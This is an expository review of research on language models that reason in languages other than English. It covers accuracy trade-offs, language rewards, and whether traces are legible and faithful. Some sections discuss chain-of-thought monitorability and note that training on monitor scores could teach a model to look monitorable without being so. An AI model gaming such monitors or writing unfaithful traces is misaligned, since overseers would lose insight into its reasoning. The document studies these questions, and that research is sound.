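Park and colleagues (2025) had already described this drift in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, calling it "cross-lingual collapse". They trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning on grade-school problems translated into Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. The updates favoured English for the same reason they favoured Chinese in the earlier worked example.

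Collapse didn't happen in every language. The same Llama model kept reasoning in Japanese and Chinese, and a small Qwen model switched away from Thai but not Ukrainian. Harder problems made collapse more likely. The Qwen model still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after training on grade-school problems, but only 14.5% when Park and colleagues added harder ones. In the Ukrainian experiment, adding a language reward kept the traces in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy. Making the model's attempts less random also largely prevented collapse, but lowered accuracy on the grade-school test by 5 to 7 points.

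Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, made the broadest comparison of this kind, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and eleven training languages. One version of each model was rewarded for thinking in English and another for thinking in the language of the question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for format and up to 0.5 for language, and a wrong answer earned nothing. On languages seen in training, the English version scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

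These losses are much smaller than those from forcing a prefix on an untrained model, which suggests that lack of training causes much of the loss in better-resourced languages. But they also look smaller because Dobler and colleagues trained a model to think in a language only if at least 2.5% of its initial traces already used it, which excluded many of the hardest cases. Their average also looks smaller because it includes automatically generated puzzles and easy arithmetic, so it isn't comparable with a loss on AIME. Even so, the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, lost more than 10 points on easy mathematics in Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

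### Four other attempts

Other teams set out to build usable models that think in the user's language. The accuracy losses they report vary widely, partly because they compare their models with different baselines.

Mistral AI described the earliest of them in *Magistral* (2025). Mistral used a language reward, and its model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on AIME 2024 in other languages than in English, a difference of one to three questions out of 30. This compares the same model on English and translated questions, so the gap combines the effects of translating the question and changing the language of the trace. Reasoning in the user's language also didn't spread far beyond the main training languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller Magistral-Small-24B wrote its traces in the user's language in 72% of cases for the best-resourced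 group of languages and 5% for the least-resourced.

Mofakhami and colleagues, at the Canadian company Cohere, dispute that thinking in the user's language has to reduce accuracy. Their model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on reasoning traces in 45 languages, mixed with ordinary multilingual instructions. They compare it with a twin that has the same base model and training data, but with every trace in English, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Over 93% of L2-Thinker's traces matched the user's language on each of six tests. Outside English, it scored 85.8% on open-ended writing against the twin's 85.3%, and 70.7% against 72.3% on everyday physical reasoning. But on PolyMath it scored 11.1% against 18.6%, about two fifths lower. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute their models' weakness on hard mathematics to the lack of reinforcement learning,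 but the English twin had none either. Their results support the claim that the loss of accuracy is small on most everyday tasks, and are consistent with Barua and colleagues' finding that it is large on long mathematical problems.

*ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, over 2.5 million translated examples per language, and followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It compared two small models trained this way with their original releases, which had thought entirely in English. After training, all the traces were in the requested language. Overall scores matched or beat the originals in German and Italian but fell short in Spanish and French. SmolLM3-3B rose from 64.9% to 70.2% in Italian. OpenThinker3-7B fell from 69.9% to 57.6% in Spanish, and on mathematics and science it stayed below its original score in all four languages. Gurgurov and colleagues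 write that reinforcement learning recovered most of the accuracy lost during fine-tuning in Spanish and French, but OpenThinker3-7B regained only about a third of its loss in Spanish. The original releases are also an easy baseline because they had no extra training. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on the English part of the same data raised its English average from 74.3% to 77.0%, so better data may have hidden some of the accuracy lost by changing language.

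Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to think in Japanese even when the question was in English. Jinnai built it from Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B with extra pretraining on Japanese text, and compared it with both Swallow and the original Qwen-3-8B. All the new model's traces contained Japanese. Its accuracy at best matched that of the baselines, and it was lower on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. Jinnai suspects that this is because most of the training questions were in English. The baselines didn't always think in English on Japanese questions; for example, 73% of Swallow's traces on Japanese GPQA contained some Japanese.

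The extra pretraining was essential. Swallow, which had it, switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When Jinnai applied the same fine-tuning and language reward to the original Qwen-3-8B, only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. A reward can only reinforce behaviour that a model sometimes produces, which is also why Dobler and colleagues set their 2.5% threshold. Like Li and colleagues, Jinnai began with an additive reward and later made the reward depend on a correct answer, because a strict reward at the start gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

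## What a trace in the user's language gives its reader

A matching rate measures how often traces are in a language the user knows. To check the Japanese geometry problem, the user also needs steps that follow from one another and lead to 113. To learn why the model answered 113, the user needs a trace that reflects how the model reached that number, a property researchers call faithfulness. A trace can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a trace in fluent Japanese can contain a step that doesn't follow, and a model can write a sound proof to justify an answer it had already reached some other way.

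Qi and colleagues argued that readable traces help people oversee and trust models, but measured only the language of the traces and the accuracy of the answers. Later studies tested the coherence and faithfulness of traces in several languages, mostly with automatic methods.

### A score of zero for the wrong language

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) includes language in its measure of whether a trace can be monitored. One model grades another's trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text without help, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility. In the paper's example, a complete German solution to an English question about a right triangle scores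 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

They use this strict rule because they assume that the first person to monitor a trace is the person who wrote the prompt, and because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They admit that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models that reason mainly in a language other than the task's. A later version might accept any high-resource language. An English trace could then get full marks for a question in Swahili, so the score would no longer show whether the user can read the trace.

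All five models graded for legibility, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 97%. But the tests, such as AIME and GPQA, were in English, so the scores are weak evidence of legibility for users of other languages. Nearly all the English traces that Qi and colleagues got for French questions, for example, would score zero.

Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train on their scores, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. A language reward trains on one part of legibility, so a high matching rate after such training is weak evidence that the traces are legible in other ways.

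### Whether the steps support the answer

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested coherence by removing the final answer from a model's reasoning and asking a second model which answer the remaining text supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if the second model's answer differed from the original. The questions were multiple-choice, mostly on history and politics, and they first translated all non-English responses into English.

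With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B produced inconsistent reasoning in 0.9% of English cases, 1.7% of Spanish, 3.2% of Hindi and 8.5% of Korean. When its final answer was wrong, the rate rose to 3.4% in English and 18.0% in Korean. Korean had the highest rate in all six models tested.

These differences are less certain than they look because the judging model agreed with the human annotators on only 15 of 24 traces (62.5%), and translation errors could look like reasoning errors. The same system translated every model's responses, so poor translation from Korean would affect all six models alike.

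A matching rate reveals little about the quality of the text, because a model can evidently write almost entirely in a language and still make many mistakes in it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to think in Greek. Before training, none of 1,000 sampled traces on Greek questions was at least 90% Greek by letter count. Afterward, 97% to 98% were. They also had a language model check the grammar of Greek text that the fine-tuned models wrote for 58 short tasks. The Alibaba model passed 42 and the OpenAI model 40, but the two NVIDIA models passed only about half. These tasks weren't thinking traces, and the grammar was no worse than before training.

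The training also shortened the traces of one fine-tuned version of the Alibaba model. On 1,000 questions, its median trace had 150 words, compared with 1,010 for the original, and it was equally accurate (72.9%). A user can check the shorter trace far more easily if it still contains the whole argument, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't test whether it does.

People other than the user may also read a trace. If a Greek company's safety reviewers work in English, they may want English traces for Greek questions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for such traces, the OpenAI model produced them in 62.5% of cases and the Alibaba model in 44.8%, while the NVIDIA models never did.

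Reviewers wouldn't solve their problem by asking the same question again in English, because an English solution is a poor guide to what a Hindi speaker saw, even when both end in the same answer. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared step-by-step solutions from six models in seven languages, keeping only pairs in which both answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 of a sentence and its translation, the average similarity of the steps was between 0.50 and 0.63. Two English solutions to paraphrases of one question were more alike, though they also differed.

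### Whether the answer depends on the trace

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first repeated the comparison between a plain instruction and prefix forcing, using general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. Forcing again brought most of the text into the requested language, but its effect on accuracy varied by model. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy across the languages fell from about 69% to 58%, while that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1 rose from about 69% to 71%. Qwen3-14B also lost six points in English, where the language of the trace hadn't changed, so the inserted sentence probably caused part of its loss. The Llama model's gain fits Barua and colleagues' finding that reasoning in the question's language lowers accuracy only slightly on questions of this type.

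They then tested faithfulness on MGSM by altering finished traces and asking the model for an answer. In one test they removed the last third of the trace, and in the other they changed a number in its last sentence. In the robe problem, "2 + 1 = 3" might become "2 + 1 = 4". If the model then answers 4, the altered text has determined its answer, but if it still answers 3, it isn't simply copying its answer from that line.

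The table shows the results for Distilled-R1-32B, with each trace in the language of its question.

| Language | Answers that copied the planted number | Accuracy lost after the planted error | Accuracy lost without the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16 points | 26 points |
| German | 43% | 57 points | 30 points |
| French | 46% | 60 points | 21 points |
| Japanese | 57% | 62 points | 30 points |
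| Chinese | 59% | 64 points | 14 points |
| Swahili | 60% | 33 points | 20 points |
| Thai | 61% | 67 points | 22 points |
| Telugu | 40% | gained 1 point | gained 22 points |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models depend more on their traces in languages other than English. For Distilled-R1-32B, the results with planted errors support this, but the results with shortened traces don't, because English ranks in the middle of the languages. The pattern also varies between models, as the 7-billion-parameter distilled model copied the planted number more often in English (56%) than in French (46%).

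A low rate of copying is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its trace or may have read it carefully and corrected the error. If models are better at catching mistakes in English, their English traces will look less faithful on this test. The Qwen3 models copied the number in 10% of cases or fewer in almost every language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the test questions in training. Yet Qwen3-14B lost 75 points in English when the last third of the trace was missing, which is hard to explain if it had memorised the answers.

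Swapping traces between languages also had large effects. Distilled-R1-14B solved 87% of Telugu questions when given its own Chinese traces for the same problems, and roughly 30% with its Telugu traces. Its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu traces. The content of a trace influences the answer. But a trace usually ends with a result that the model can copy, so none of these tests shows that the model reached the result by the steps it wrote down.

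### Fluent Swahili and useful explanation

Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, trained a model called Fikiria to solve school mathematics problems with explanations that a Swahili-speaking student could follow. They turned off the base model's thinking mode, which tended to bring in English, and trained the written solution itself. They fine-tuned the model on about 2,300 translated problems and then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

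reward = format × (0.25 × similarity to a Swahili reference solution + 0.50 × correct answer)

The format term is 1 if the response has the right markers, an equation and enough text, and 0 otherwise. The similarity term counts the short runs of characters and words that the solution shares with the reference. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution containing "12 − 5 = 8" would score nearly as well as one containing "12 − 5 = 7".

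On 250 Swahili problems, the 14-billion-parameter Fikiria scored 79.2% and GPT-4o scored 68.0%. Part of this gap comes from strict marking, which rejected answers such as "$18" where "18" was expected. GPT-4o scored 78.8% in an earlier evaluation that used the best prompt for each model. The two models may therefore be about equally accurate.

Two native speakers, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania, then compared the models' solutions to 54 problems without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4o's overall, by an estimated 24.5 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 40). When they preferred Fikiria's, the most common reason was better Swahili (12 of 22 cases). When they preferred GPT-4o's, they mostly cited clearer explanation or better reasoning, and mentioned its Swahili only 10% of the time.

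Both annotators were co-authors of the study, but any bias toward their own model would have worked against this result. A bigger problem is that they gave the same verdict on only 41% of the problems, and one called 51% of the comparisons ties while the other called none. The size of the preference is therefore uncertain, but the reasons they gave are consistent with the reward, which was based on resemblance to Swahili text and not on clarity. Lundin and colleagues didn't train a version without the similarity term, so the term's effect on the explanations is unknown.

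The annotators were also researchers with scientific training, so their preferences may differ from those of students. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies of how interpretable traces are, but all the participants were in the United States. No published experiment seems to have given some people a trace in their own language and others one in English, then compared how many errors each group caught. Dozens of experiments have measured the loss of accuracy, but the benefit that would justify it is still an assumption.

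### Translating the trace afterwards

A model can also think in English and have another system translate the finished trace. Translating the trace doesn't affect the answer, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The translation is also as reliable a guide to how the model reached its answer as the English trace, except where the translator makes a mistake.

Such mistakes are a serious risk in long traces. Mofakhami and colleagues used machine translation to make their training data. They warn that traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, that developers don't usually train translation systems on such text, and that a small error can spoil the logic of a whole argument. They removed traces that discussed translation or named a target language, because these become inconsistent when translated. Traces in which the model quotes a phrase from the user's question and tries to work out its meaning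 in English could cause similar trouble. A reader who knows no English can't tell whether an odd step comes from the model or the translator.

Translating an English trace for the user also doesn't correct a question the model misread. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* estimated what share of QwQ-32B's wrong answers with English traces came from translation errors that reasoning in the question's language would have avoided. On MGSM the share ranged from 30% in high-resource languages to 77% in low-resource ones, and on GPQA from 33% to 44%. GPT-4o-mini judged only the wrong answers, so these figures don't mean that English traces are less accurate overall. A translated trace might still help the user notice the mistake. In the Swahili problem about oranges, the user knows that one orange was bad and could see that the trace had left it out.

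### What commercial models show

Users of closed commercial models usually can't read the full trace in any language. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, developers never receive Claude's raw trace, but they can receive a summary written by a different model. With recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they receive the summary only if they request it. The documentation's section on summaries doesn't specify their language.

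OpenAI's arrangement appears similar. *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes documentation according to which developers receive a summary only if they request one. In another thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer understood that OpenAI provides the raw reasoning text only for its open gpt-oss model.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace, but the trace isn't always in the user's language. Of the models Mofakhami and colleagues tested, even those best at keeping to the user's language, such as Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, didn't do so perfectly.

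With a closed model, a company could write its summaries in the user's language without changing the language the model thinks in. This would give the user a readable account without making the model less accurate, but the user couldn't check what the summary had left out.
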